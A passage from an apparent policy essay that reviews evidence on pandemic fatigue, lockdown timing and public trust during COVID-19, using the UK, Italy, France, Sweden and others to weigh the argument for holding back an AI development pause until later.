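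The rest could be fatigue, but the researchers were careful not to claim that it was. Police may have enforced the rules less strictly over time, and there are no good international data on enforcement. People may have learned how to go out without catching the virus. Europeans may also have been unusually frightened in the spring after watching the outbreak in Italy, and death figures don't measure that fear.

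Evidence from the pandemic's second year points less to fatigue. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* (Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Support for most measures fell as hospital admissions fell, rose when admissions rose again in late 2021, and then fell again. If people had simply tired of the measures, support would not have risen again after a year of restrictions.

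The Dutch participants' behavior changed less than their support for the rules. They kept wearing masks on public transport and avoiding crowds, with only small declines. They became more likely to test for COVID-19 when they had symptoms, probably because home tests had become available. At the start, they followed the rule on keeping a safe distance less than the rules on masks, crowds and staying at home with symptoms, and distancing declined further.

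Gootjes and colleagues concluded that there was no general fatigue, since fatigue should have reduced all the behaviours together. That test is demanding, because a person can be tired of avoiding friends without minding a mask on the bus. The decline in distancing is consistent with that kind of selective fatigue.

The Dutch results also weakly support the habit picture. People who kept their distance more than usual at one survey tended to support the rule more at the next. When the threat was changing quickly, this link was at least as strong as the link from support to later distancing. People may come to approve of what they are already doing, although the study can't show that the behaviour caused the approval.

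### Asking people whether they are tired

In all this evidence, fatigue is inferred from behaviour. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* instead asked people in Denmark and Germany how much they agreed with six statements, such as "I am losing my spirit to fight against COVID-19".

Fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021. It then fell in both countries until September, after levelling off for a while in Germany. The rise and fall remained when the researchers allowed for cases, deaths and the strictness of the rules.

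Fatigue had a small effect on behaviour. People who were more fatigued reported less distancing and mask-wearing, but worry about the virus often predicted behaviour better. Fatigue was most strongly linked to following the news less, partly because the fatigue scale measures whether people are sick of the subject.

The Danish researchers also surveyed some of the same people repeatedly, so they could see whether a person's behavior changed as their fatigue did. When people became more fatigued than usual, they followed hygiene advice slightly less and kept up with the news less. The researchers reported no such effect on distancing or masks, although people should have distanced less as they became more fatigued if growing fatigue had caused the decline in distancing. The main difference was between people who were generally more fatigued and people who were generally less so.

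An experiment with 1,584 Americans suggests that fatigue played a somewhat larger role. The researchers asked some participants to write about things that had recently discouraged them from following the advice, and others about things that had encouraged them. The first group then scored higher on the fatigue scale, and their average intention to follow the advice was 5.65, compared with 5.94 in the second group. But a few minutes of writing about bad experiences doesn't closely reproduce the effect of six months of restrictions, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

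For a second pause, it matters most whether fatigue from one round carries over into the next. The researchers who developed the scale said they didn't know whether people recover fully between short waves or whether each wave leaves them a little more tired than the last. In Britain, psychological distress rose in spring 2020 and was back to its pre-pandemic level by September, which suggests recovery. But some research has found that, contrary to what most people expect, a break from an unpleasant experience makes the whole experience harder to bear, because people stop getting used to it.

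### What people reported and what they did

Most of these figures are self-reported, and people exaggerate how well they behave. *A systematic review of observational methods used to quantify personal protective behaviours* (Davies, Mowbray and colleagues, 2022) found 21 studies that compared self-reports with direct observation. In some settings, people reported up to five times as much adherence as observers saw. Among American home-care nurses, hand hygiene was 99% by self-report and 46% by observation.

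The gap between reported and observed behavior could be even wider for masks. In Kenya, people said they had gone without a mask on 12% of their outings, but observers saw no mask on 90% of the people they watched in public, according to *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya*. The 90% adherence that Reicher and Drury cited for Britain might therefore be too high, though they also pointed to observations in public places. Nearly all the studies in the review were about handwashing, and none compared reported with observed distancing.

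Exaggeration matters less for trends than for levels. If people overstate their adherence by the same amount in April and November, the measured change between the two months is still accurate. The amount of exaggeration could have changed for masks, since admitting to going without one probably became more embarrassing as masks became normal. For distancing, the decline also appears in phone data, which don't rely on self-reports.

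### Costs that build up and costs that shrink

Staying at home and keeping away from other people declined the most. Both become harder to bear the longer they last. Missing every family dinner for six months is a much bigger loss than missing one, and practice doesn't make it much easier. Similarly, a business owner might survive one month without customers but not eight.

In *Patterns and predictors of adherence to health-protective measures during COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers two rounds of a UK survey, the share of people who always wore masks indoors rose from 80% to 92%, while the share who always washed their hands regularly stayed at about 63%. Wearing a mask is hardest at first, when it feels strange and masks are hard to find. After a few weeks, people own several and put one on without thinking. Handwashing was already a habit before the pandemic.

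Masks are easy to wear, but their use may also have risen because early shortages ended, official advice about them became clearer, and many governments made them compulsory. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* found that pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden wore masks more as the pandemic went on, even though Swedish authorities didn't officially recommend them. The same women's adherence to precautions in general declined.

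Wearing a mask is also harder with friends than among strangers, because it can seem unfriendly. *Heterogeneous impact of mask mandates on U.S. masking behavior* compares the two weeks before American mask mandates with the two weeks after. The share of people wearing masks rose from 74% to 84% in grocery stores, but only from 33% to 38% with friends and family, where the researchers estimated that the mandates themselves had made almost no difference.

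The habit didn't always last, either. *Predicting health behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed several thousand people five times and found that mask-wearing declined faster than handwashing, especially towards the end. *Trends in the Use of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions in Schools* reports that 79% of education workers always wore a mask at work in spring 2021, when they had to, but only 20% did in the following year's autumn and winter term, after the rule had ended. Vaccines had made the virus less dangerous by then, so many had good reason to stop. But the drop also suggests that people can get used to a rule and still abandon the behaviour once the rule ends.

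## Did a second or third lockdown work less well than the first?

Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, studied 152 countries up to the end of 2020, when many governments were ordering a second lockdown. They measured strictness with an Oxford University index that scores eight kinds of restriction, including school closures and stay-at-home orders, from 0 to 100. They also counted how many days each country had already spent at 70 or above, which they treated as strict lockdown. If lockdowns become less effective with use, tightening the rules should prevent fewer deaths as that count rises.

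The results matched this prediction. Over the whole year, a substantial tightening (one standard deviation on the index) cut deaths by up to 75% compared with the researchers' projection without it. After 120 days of strict lockdown, the reduction in deaths was significantly smaller and faded sooner.

It is less clear that people tiring of the rules was the cause. If people were ignoring later lockdowns, the virus should have spread more easily during them. But the researchers found no significant difference in the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects). The rules also seemed to reduce travel to work less after 120 days, but that difference wasn't significant either.

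Cutting trips to work by the same amount prevented fewer deaths later on than it had earlier. Reluctance to stay at home can't explain the difference, because people were staying at home in both cases. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people may have tired of masks and distancing as well, though mask-wearing was generally rising in 2020. They also acknowledge that better testing and treatment may have left fewer deaths for a lockdown to prevent.

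The study can't show whether a break between lockdowns helps, because the researchers in effect assumed that lost tolerance doesn't recover. Their count of strict days never falls, so a country that had 120 days of lockdown in one stretch gets the same score as a country that had two 60-day lockdowns separated by a summer without one.

### How fast one lockdown wore off

*Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month* (Joshi and Musalem, 2021) used Google's phone location data to track workplace visits in 93 countries during their first lockdowns. In the median country, visits were 36% below normal when the lockdown began and fell by about another 18 percentage points over the next two weeks. They were lowest on day 18. Four weeks later, visits had recovered 30% of the drop.

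The researchers projected each country's trend forward and estimated that a typical lockdown would lose all its effect on movement in about 112 days. Movement would then be back at its level in the two weeks before the lockdown, which was below normal because many people were already travelling less.

Something other than lost patience may explain some of this decline. Joshi and Musalem counted a lockdown as continuing while a general stay-at-home order was in force, even if the government had loosened it to allow daily exercise and essential trips, or had let some workplaces reopen. They also didn't adjust for infections.

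Movement rebounded somewhat more in countries where people had already cut their travel before the lockdown, though the link was weak. Joshi and Musalem think these people tired sooner because they had been staying at home for longer. Movement also rebounded more where it had dropped furthest, partly because an unusually quiet week makes both the drop before it and the rebound after it look large.

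Because the study covers only first lockdowns, it shows the effect of a lockdown's length, not of repeated lockdowns. *Associations between COVID-19 Pandemic, Lockdown Measures and Human Mobility* covers a longer period, from March 2020 to February 2021, in 86 countries. People moved about more from mid-May to mid-October, then significantly less in most countries once governments brought restrictions back for the winter. So a new lockdown could still work in November even if the first had lost much of its effect in spring, although the winter wave had also given people a new reason to stay at home.

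### Looser rules in France, stricter rules in England

*Adherence and sustainability of interventions informing optimal control against the COVID-19 pandemic* (Di Domenico, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2021) compared the Paris region's two lockdowns in 2020. During the first, which began in March and lasted eight weeks, people made 68.9% fewer trips than before the pandemic, and this reduction stayed fairly constant. During the first three weeks of the second, which began at the end of October, they made only 42.6% fewer trips. In the fourth week, under the same rules, the reduction shrank to 34.3% and the estimated reproduction number rose by about 11%.

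Most of the difference between the two lockdowns was there from the start. In the autumn, the French government kept schools open and let more people go to work, so many more trips were legal. Some people may also have been less willing to stay at home than in March, but the data can't separate the two causes. The change in the fourth week is better evidence of fatigue, because the rules were the same. But that change was about eight points, compared with a gap of 26 points at the start, and the evidence comes from a single week. Fear of catching the virus also fell in France between October and the following April, so some people may have relaxed because they felt safer.

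England is a better test because it had three national lockdowns in ten months, and one survey ran through all of them. Gimma, Munday and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 19,914 participants, many of them repeatedly, whom they had met in person the day before. Parents answered for children. The table shows how the average number of contacts differed from the first lockdown:

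| Period | Adults 18–59 | Adults 60 and over | Children 5–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, rules relaxed | +59% | +51% | +36% |
| September and October, schools open | +42% | +33% | +203% |
| Second lockdown (November), schools open | +6% | +2% | +180% |
| Christmas | −4% | +5% | −14% |
| Third lockdown (January to early March 2021), schools closed | −12% | −12% | −14% |

Adults had almost as few contacts in the second lockdown as in the first, and fewer still in the third. Children's contacts depended mainly on whether schools were open. If tolerance were a stock, the third lockdown should have reduced contacts the least. The result doesn't fit the muscle picture either, because English adults had only about five weeks to recover between the second and third lockdowns. It fits the habit picture, but the third lockdown also coincided with a deadly wave of infection, which gave people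 a stronger reason to comply.

The survey's figures for the first and third lockdowns come from different groups of people, because the researchers replaced the whole panel in August 2020. They also didn't ask about large groups of contacts until mid-May 2020, so they may have missed many of the people whom nurses or shop assistants met early in the first lockdown. Counting those contacts would raise the first lockdown's figures and make the third look even better by comparison.

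It might also explain an apparent exception. According to *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, the share of people in the UK with more than 20 contacts in a day was lowest in the first lockdown, at 0.4%. One such person can infect many others, but a survey without a question about groups is more likely to miss them than other people.

Fatigue may have been clearer between lockdowns than during them. After the first lockdown, adults' contacts stayed low until August, long after the government had begun to ease the rules. After the second, contacts rose within weeks, although many restrictions remained. People apparently became quicker to use whatever freedom they had, but they still gave it up when the next lockdown came. The approach of Christmas may also have brought people together sooner.

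### Fewer contacts left to cut

A later lockdown can look weaker because people are already careful when it starts. Before the pandemic, adults under 60 in the UK had about 11 contacts a day. In England, they never averaged more than five in the following year, even in the summer of 2020. The November lockdown therefore had far fewer contacts to remove than the March lockdown. It cut contacts by about a quarter from their autumn level, leaving adults with nearly as few as in the spring.

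Whether the second lockdown worked less well than the first depends on the measure. It changed behaviour less, but people behaved in much the same way during both. Researchers who compare countries usually estimate how much difference the rules made, so they can find a smaller effect even where people are still complying.

The third lockdown is an extreme case. Over Christmas, adults under 60 were already having slightly fewer contacts than in the first lockdown, because of the holiday and tighter rules in parts of the country. The January order reduced their contacts by only about another 8%. Its main effect was to keep contacts low, since without it many people would have gone back to work and children to school.

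The virus also changed. Di Domenico and colleagues estimated that, under the curfew in force around Paris in January 2021, the reproduction number was 0.90 for the older strains and 1.43 for the new Alpha variant. With the same people following the same rules, the older strains therefore declined while Alpha spread. Someone comparing lockdowns by infections could easily blame lower compliance when the cause was a more contagious virus.

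Melbourne went through six lockdowns, lasting 262 days in total. The long second lockdown, in the winter and spring of 2020, brought new infections in the state of Victoria down from several hundred a day to none. During the sixth, in 2021, infections kept rising and some residents held angry protests. But the Delta variant circulating by then was much more contagious, so the rising infections don't show how much less people were complying.

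### Strict rules wore off faster but still did more

In November 2020, Italy began placing each region in a colour-coded tier based on how serious its outbreak was. Regions in the yellow tier had a night curfew, and restaurants stopped serving at 6pm. In the orange tier, restaurants closed and people could not leave their municipality without a good reason. In the red tier, people had to stay at home except for work, health and other approved reasons, and most shops closed. Every region spent time in all three tiers over the next seven months, so researchers could compare the same region under different rules.

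In *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022) compared tiers of restrictions using Facebook data on movement and Google data on time spent at home. Movement rose gradually in every tier, but faster in the stricter red tier. Over two weeks, it rose by about 1% in yellow and about 3% in red. The difference between tiers was smaller in the Google data. The results held after the researchers adjusted for infections, hospital admissions and admissions to intensive care, so falling danger doesn't easily explain them.

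Even so, people in red regions moved about much less, starting some 20 points lower than people in yellow regions. At the rates the researchers measured, a region would have had to stay in red for about four months before its residents moved around as much as people in a newly yellow region. A government that chose mild rules because their effect would last better would have given up a large reduction in movement to avoid losing some of it slowly.

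Apart from the changes within each tier, movement in Italy also rose by more than 15 points over the seven months, so a region that entered the red tier in May would have started with noticeably more movement than one that entered it in November. This could be fatigue that lasts from one round of restrictions to the next, which is what worries people who want to save a pause for later. It could also be the spring weather, which the researchers didn't adjust for, since both companies compared movement with a period in early 2020. Vaccination had also begun, and may have made people feel safer.

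If strict rules achieve more but wear off faster, it makes sense to keep them short. Di Domenico and colleagues tested this idea by simulating lockdowns of two to eight weeks in the Paris region from late March 2021. Their strict lockdown reduced movement as much as the real lockdown of spring 2020 did, and their moderate one as much as the lockdown that autumn. They calculated a "distress index" by adding up the weekly reductions in movement, scaled so that eight weeks of strict lockdown scored 10.

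A strict two-week lockdown scored below 4 for distress, as did moderate lockdowns of less than six weeks. But the strict lockdown led to about 23,000 hospital admissions by the end of June, compared with an average of 47,000 for the moderate lockdowns and curfews that also scored below 4. Six or eight weeks of moderate lockdown caused about as much distress as a strict month but put about three times as many people in hospital. When the researchers assumed that people would comply less over time, the moderate lockdowns did worse still, and some eventually achieved less than a simple curfew.

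These results depend on how the researchers defined distress. Their index measures how much less people travel, not how they feel, so someone who breaks the rules lowers the score. It also treats one week of severe restriction as equal to two weeks at half the severity. Some people may find the severe week much worse, especially if they live alone or lose their income at once.

There is some evidence that a lockdown's length bothers people more than its strictness. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes an experiment in Germany in which people's acceptance of a lockdown fell mainly as its duration increased, and the number of activities it restricted made little difference. People in a Spanish survey were also less willing to accept longer confinements.

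### When the end date moves

Italy's first national lockdown was supposed to end on 3 April 2020, but the government extended it to 13 April and then to 3 May. In *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023) studied how people react to such extensions. They surveyed about 900 Italians in mid-March and similar numbers in early and late April.

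The researchers first reminded participants of the official end date and asked when they thought the lockdown would really end. They then described three possible extensions, in random order, lasting a few weeks, a few months, or as long as necessary. After each one, participants said whether they would isolate themselves more, less, or about as much as before.

Most people said they would carry on as before. The share who said they would isolate less rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one. Expectations mattered too. When an extension was much longer than people had expected, their odds of isolating less, rather than carrying on as before, were about twice as high as when it matched their expectations. For people who had believed the official date, an unexpected extension made the odds more than two and a half times as high. Extensions shorter than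 expected had little effect, so a government gains much less goodwill by ending a lockdown early than it loses by ending one late.

These were intentions, not actions. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people's expectations, so those who expected an early end may have already taken the virus less seriously. When the researchers adjusted for fear of the disease in the first survey, the pattern was similar.

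Italians' behavior that spring fits the survey. In March, fewer than 3% of participants thought the lockdown would end on time, so the first extension surprised almost nobody, and phone data show that people still kept their distance. By late April, nearly 40% believed the official end date. People had started coming closer together again after the second extension, though the weather was also improving and deaths were falling.

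Participants reacted worst to an indefinite extension, which is evidence against leaving the end date open. Briscese and colleagues recommend that governments describe a restriction as temporary, warn that they may have to extend it, and if possible name the criteria they will use to decide. For AI, that might mean announcing a six-month pause and the safety tests that developers must pass before training resumes. A minister who promises a firm end date to win support takes a bigger risk, because the people who trust the promise most are the most likely to turn against the pause if it is extended.

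### Why tolerance in China seemed to give way at once

Most of these studies show compliance declining gradually, but China's zero-COVID policy, which aimed to eliminate every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, ended abruptly. In late November 2022, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, which had been under restrictions for months. People in many Chinese cities then protested against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the rules.

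People had shown signs of weariness long before. *Prevalence and influencing factors of pandemic fatigue among Chinese public in Xi'an* reports a survey from January and February 2022, around the end of a strict lockdown in Xi'an. Nearly half of the 1,354 respondents reported pandemic fatigue, and their most common complaint was being sick of hearing about COVID-19. Fatigue was more common among people who feared the disease, and somewhat more common among people whose work the pandemic had affected. More lockdowns and rounds of testing followed in other cities that year, and *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* mentions them as a possible cause of further fatigue.

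Chinese authorities enforced lockdowns strictly, so people who lost patience still couldn't go out more. Phone data would have shown a compliant city until shortly before the protests. In a country with weaker enforcement, the same frustration would probably have appeared earlier, as a gradual rise in movement like the one in Italy.

Besides the protests, the government was under pressure from the Omicron variant, which was spreading faster than local officials could contain it, and from the economic damage the lockdowns were causing. Since the policy was already failing to stop infections, its collapse doesn't show that people would have rejected further lockdowns if they had been effective.

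## What happened when governments held restrictions back to save public patience?

In early March 2020, before Britain had ordered anyone to stay at home, two of the government's most senior advisers warned against starting restrictions too soon because people would tire of them. Their reasoning closely resembles the case for saving an AI pause for later. Both arguments hold that if people will tolerate only so much restriction, a government should save it for when it does the most good.

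### Where the fatigue argument came from

On 9 March, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, argued that it was too soon for a lockdown because people would "understandably get fatigued" and the effort would be hard to sustain. Three days later, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, argued that people who began staying home too early would lose patience when staying home mattered most. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a paper on the origins of this idea, infers that both men had received the same advice.

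It is still unclear who gave it. The obvious candidate was SPI-B, a panel of behavioural scientists that advised SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group in emergencies. But The Independent reported that Robert West, an SPI-B member who later co-wrote the critique of fatigue by Michie and colleagues, told the BBC that the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B". He added that nobody would find it in the scientific literature.

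SAGE did discuss the problem, though. Its minutes for 13 March record some evidence that quarantine becomes harder to comply with the longer it lasts: "The evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." SAGE had no comparable evidence about social distancing. A Downing Street spokesperson later defended Whitty by saying that SAGE had agreed on the need to weigh the measures' impact against how long people could keep them up.

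To decide when to start a lockdown, ministers needed to know how quickly people would tire of it compared with how quickly the epidemic would grow, so even strong evidence that people tire would not have been enough. Starting a week early could matter a great deal if people would give up after three weeks, but would hardly matter if they could keep going for three months. SAGE had no way to tell which was closer to the truth.

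*The UK COVID-19 Response* describes how behavioural scientists objected at the time that a hunch that people might get tired was not a good enough reason to hold back a measure that could save lives. Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics was more sympathetic. In *separating behavioural science from the herd* (2020), he thought it reasonable to suppose that people would eventually find a strict lockdown difficult to follow. Distancing did later decline, which gives him some support. But the government was deciding whether to delay by days or weeks, and English adults kept their contacts low until August.

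### Other reasons for the delay

The fatigue argument was one cause of the delay, but probably not the main one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, called February 2020 "a lost month". Whitty didn't publicly warn about fatigue until 9 March, so the fatigue argument is unlikely to explain much of the time lost in February.

A bigger problem was that officials did not know how far the virus had spread, because Britain could do few tests. The health department also gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. By 3 March, according to *Domesticating models*, SAGE was discussing a statement from its modelling group that sustained transmission within the UK was highly likely. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had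 estimated.

The government had also aimed to slow the virus rather than stop it, and had no plan for a lockdown. Containment had failed by 12 March. Yet Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported from the Inquiry's findings that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization.

The worry about fatigue therefore probably had the most influence in the week or so before 16 March, when the government held back measures that it could already have introduced. On 16 March it advised people to keep their distance and asked whole households to quarantine if someone fell ill. On 23 March it ordered everyone to stay at home. Officials overrode the worry because they had learned that the epidemic was much further advanced than they had thought, not because they had learned anything reassuring about fatigue.

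The Inquiry criticised how the idea of behavioural fatigue had reached ministers. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cites the advice as an example of poor accountability. The Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams, and the government made too little use of SPI-B. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a government unit, also described the episode as decision-making "at odds with behavioural science".

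Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two epidemiologists critical of the Inquiry, think it should have gone further. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they point out that the Inquiry treats fatigue as an assumption that proved incorrect but does not explain why advisers failed to challenge it. SAGE's minutes suggest one reason was that the idea seemed like common sense.

### What a week's delay cost

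Hallett concluded that if the lockdown had begun on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England's first wave up to 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

The numbers closely match the results of a model that Knock, Whittles, Lees and colleagues at Imperial College London published in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021). They fitted a simulation of the virus's spread, in care homes and in the wider community, to data from each English region. When they reran it with the lockdown a week earlier, deaths in the first wave fell from about 48,600 to 25,600, with a wide plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400.

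A week could matter so much because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every four days, they more than triple in a week, and everyone who catches the virus that week can pass it on.

The estimate drew criticism immediately. The Spectator's *Covid report* (2025) noted complaints that modelling can't establish anything. UnHerd (2025) called the figure "simply not credible". It cited a review that found lockdowns had cut COVID deaths by just over 3% on average, and a *Health Economics* study that found no evidence that lockdowns around the world had saved lives.

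The 3% figure matches a review by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, which compared the lockdowns of spring 2020 with milder policies that relied on recommendations. This average mixes countries that acted early with countries that acted late, so it is little help in estimating how much difference one week made in England. International comparisons can also make lockdowns look useless because governments tend to order them where deaths are already rising. Still, these comparisons are a good reason not to assume that compulsory rules caused everything that followed.

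The statistician Simon Wood made a more serious criticism of models like Imperial's in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021). Working backwards from dates of death, he estimated that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown began. If so, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution caused much of the fall, and the Imperial model overestimates the lockdown's effect.

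However, the government had delayed its advice as well as its lockdown, so Wood's result does not help the case for waiting. Hallett thinks that if the measures of 16 March had come earlier, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary. That is more likely, and the delay looks even worse, if mild measures were as powerful as Wood's analysis suggests.

None of this directly tests whether people would have tired of the restrictions. Researchers who simulate a lockdown a week earlier usually assume that people would have complied just as well, but fewer people had died by then, so some might have seen less reason to stay at home. The estimate also ends on 1 July, and some of the people who would have escaped infection in the spring might have caught the virus in the winter, before they could get a vaccine.

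### The short lockdown that England declined

In September 2020 the government had much better data, and its scientists proposed a short, early lockdown called a circuit breaker. Angela McLean, a government science adviser, told the Inquiry that they first raised it with Boris Johnson, the prime minister, on 20 September. She could not remember him saying anything in response. The scientists repeated the advice the next day, and SAGE met again on 24 September. According to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*, McLean described that month as the worst moment of the pandemic because ministers did not act.

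The government tried weaker measures instead, including the "rule of six", which limited how many people could meet. SAGE had warned that such measures were unlikely to work. Johnson kept changing his mind about tougher ones, and England entered a four-week lockdown on 5 November, more than six weeks after it was first proposed. Ministers were also considering the economy, so they did not delay purely to save public patience, but the case still shows what can happen when a government holds restrictions back.

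Hallett believes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, or possibly prevented it. The strain on public patience would have depended on which of these happened. If two weeks of lockdown in September had prevented the four weeks in November, people would have spent two fewer weeks in lockdown. If it had only cut the November lockdown to two weeks, they would have spent just as long in lockdown, though fewer of them would have died.

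Wales and Northern Ireland did order short lockdowns, with disappointing results. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions. According to *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), a post on a local news blog, they did not ask for modelling of a two-week "firebreak" until 11 October, and the firebreak began only on 23 October. That was too late to reduce transmission much, and the Welsh government relaxed the rules too quickly afterwards. Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations between August and December.

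In Northern Ireland, advisers asked for six weeks of restrictions, but ministers chose four, starting on 16 October. Ministers then extended the restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week, and brought them back for two more. Cases rose by 25% in the week without restrictions. In total, people lived under seven weeks of restrictions, one more than the advisers had requested.

Scotland did better that autumn. It quickly imposed strict local measures when outbreaks appeared, cases grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown until the winter. The more contagious Alpha variant then spread through all four nations. Until 19 December, their governments still planned to relax the rules for Christmas, and another lockdown followed in January. An English circuit breaker in September would probably not have prevented the January lockdown.

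### Sweden's plan for rules that people could keep

Sweden's Public Health Agency also worried about how long people could keep following restrictions, but drew a different conclusion. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, expected a long pandemic and wanted measures that people could sustain throughout. The agency mainly relied on advising people, for example to work from home and to stay in if they had any symptoms. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved older students to remote lessons, but restaurants and schools for children under 16 stayed open.

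The Swedish agency made better use of the fatigue argument than Britain did, because its plan depended much less on timing. It wanted to start with light restrictions and keep them, whereas Whitty and Vallance wanted to delay heavy restrictions until the right moment, which required someone to identify that moment.

Sweden was also less unusual in the spring than it is reputed to be. Wood estimated that fatal infections began to fall there only a day or two later than in the UK, even though Sweden had no general stay-at-home order.

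Sweden's official Corona Commission found in its final report of February 2022 that the country had been broadly right to rely on voluntary advice, which left people more personal freedom than in many other countries. It was not convinced that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns were necessary. But it also found that Sweden should have taken more rigorous and intrusive measures in February and March 2020.

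International comparisons support both halves of that verdict. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that, in each of the pandemic's first two years, Sweden had about 56 more deaths per 100,000 people than normal, the UK had about 109, and Norway had almost none. Britain's heavier restrictions did not guarantee a better result than Sweden's lighter ones, though Sweden also has fewer crowded cities and more people who live alone.

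Sweden's comparison with Norway is harder to dismiss because the two countries are so alike. Norway closed its schools and many businesses on 12 March 2020, when it had very few deaths, and started reopening nurseries on 20 April. Acting early did not commit Norwegians to months of severe restrictions. Luck may explain part of the difference between the two countries, since many people in Stockholm brought the virus home from skiing holidays just before anyone was looking for it.

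Sweden's first rules also weren't enough for the whole pandemic. In November 2020, as a second wave grew, the government limited public gatherings to eight people, and in January 2021 a new law allowed it to close businesses. It is hard to say whether Swedes complied for longer because the rules were mild, since they had given up less to begin with and so had fewer activities to resume.

### Why a late lockdown has to last longer

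Infections usually rise much faster than a lockdown can bring them down. Suppose they double every four days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. If a government waits eight days to lock down, infections quadruple, and it then needs four extra weeks of lockdown to bring them back to where they were.

A government that waits to lock down needs extra weeks to bring infections down. It could end the lockdown sooner, but then more people would be infected when the next wave began. Either way, it would still need to stop infections from growing again, as it would have if it had acted earlier. That takes roughly the same restraint at 1,000 new infections a day as at 100,000, because each infected person must pass the virus to no more than one other on average.

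Whitty was still right that a government can act too early. Locking down a town months before the virus arrives uses up patience and prevents very little. But England was not in that position in mid-March. The government kept most restrictions in place until 4 July, almost 15 weeks after the lockdown began. Starting on 16 March would have added a week at most and would probably have allowed the restrictions to end sooner, so it is hard to see how it could have used up the public's patience.

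Delay may also have made people less willing to comply later. In the post *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, the mathematician Christina Pagel blames the government's failures for late action and thousands of deaths, and also for mistrust that reduced adherence. The effect on adherence is harder to measure, because so much else damaged trust in the same months.

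Holding restrictions back saves public patience only if the government recognises when they are needed and acts in time, and if waiting doesn't make heavier restrictions necessary. Britain acted too late in March 2020 partly because it had poor data, so better monitoring might have prevented that delay. In September it again failed to act in time, despite having better data and clear advice, so better monitoring would not have solved the problem.

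Delaying a lockdown meant that more restraint was needed later, and this is the biggest difference between the virus and AI as Shulman describes it. A week of lockdown did more if it came early, whereas Shulman expects each month of an AI pause to hold back more progress if the pause comes late, when AI is speeding up its own development. His argument for waiting would be much weaker if delay also made an AI pause harder to carry out, for example because many more developers had by then acquired the chips to train dangerous models.

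## Did the restrictions cost governments trust and power?

The first lockdowns made governments more popular. In March 2020 an online survey was under way in 15 Western European countries, and seven of them, including Italy, France and the UK, went into lockdown during it. *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) compared people who answered before their country's lockdown began with those who answered after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political leanings, so any difference in how they saw their government probably came from events in between.

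After the lockdowns began, support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher, and support for all governing parties combined was 6 points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Lockdowns added to leaders' political capital rather than using it up, at least in the few weeks that the survey covered.

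### Whether lockdowns or fear raised support

A second lockdown could raise support for governments again if the first rise came from people rewarding them for doing something difficult but necessary. But if the rise was a rally effect driven by fear, the extra support would fade as people got used to the danger.

Bol and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found no sign that support rose with the number of deaths, as it should have if fear of the disease were the cause. Milder measures, such as closing schools or workplaces, had no effect on support. Leaders also gained little from announcing a lockdown on television, since support rose only slightly between the announcement and the start of the lockdown, and that rise could have been due to chance.

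Schraff's *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic* (2021) used a Dutch household survey from the same month and reached the opposite conclusion. Infections were growing exponentially, so people's anxiety may have been growing faster each day. Bol and colleagues had allowed for support rising by the same amount every day. If support was also rising faster each day, it would have been higher late in the month than a straight line predicts, and they would have attributed the difference to the lockdown. Once Schraff allowed for a curved trend, the effect of the lockdown disappeared, but trust was still linked to the number of infections.

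A second Dutch study, Hegewald and Schraff's *Who rallies around the flag?*, supports the same conclusion. It followed the same people from before the pandemic into its first wave and found that trust rose most among older people, who were most at risk from the virus.

The increase didn't last. Studies that combine many polls suggest a "boom-and-bust cycle" in political trust, according to *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* reports that in four Western democracies, support for the political system fell during the pandemic's first year, while support for democracy itself and people's solidarity with one another held up. A rally effect would produce this pattern, and so would Bol and colleagues' explanation if people came to think their governments were handling the later stages badly. Either way, the spring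 2020 peak is a misleading baseline for measuring what governments lost.

### How much distrust came from fatigue

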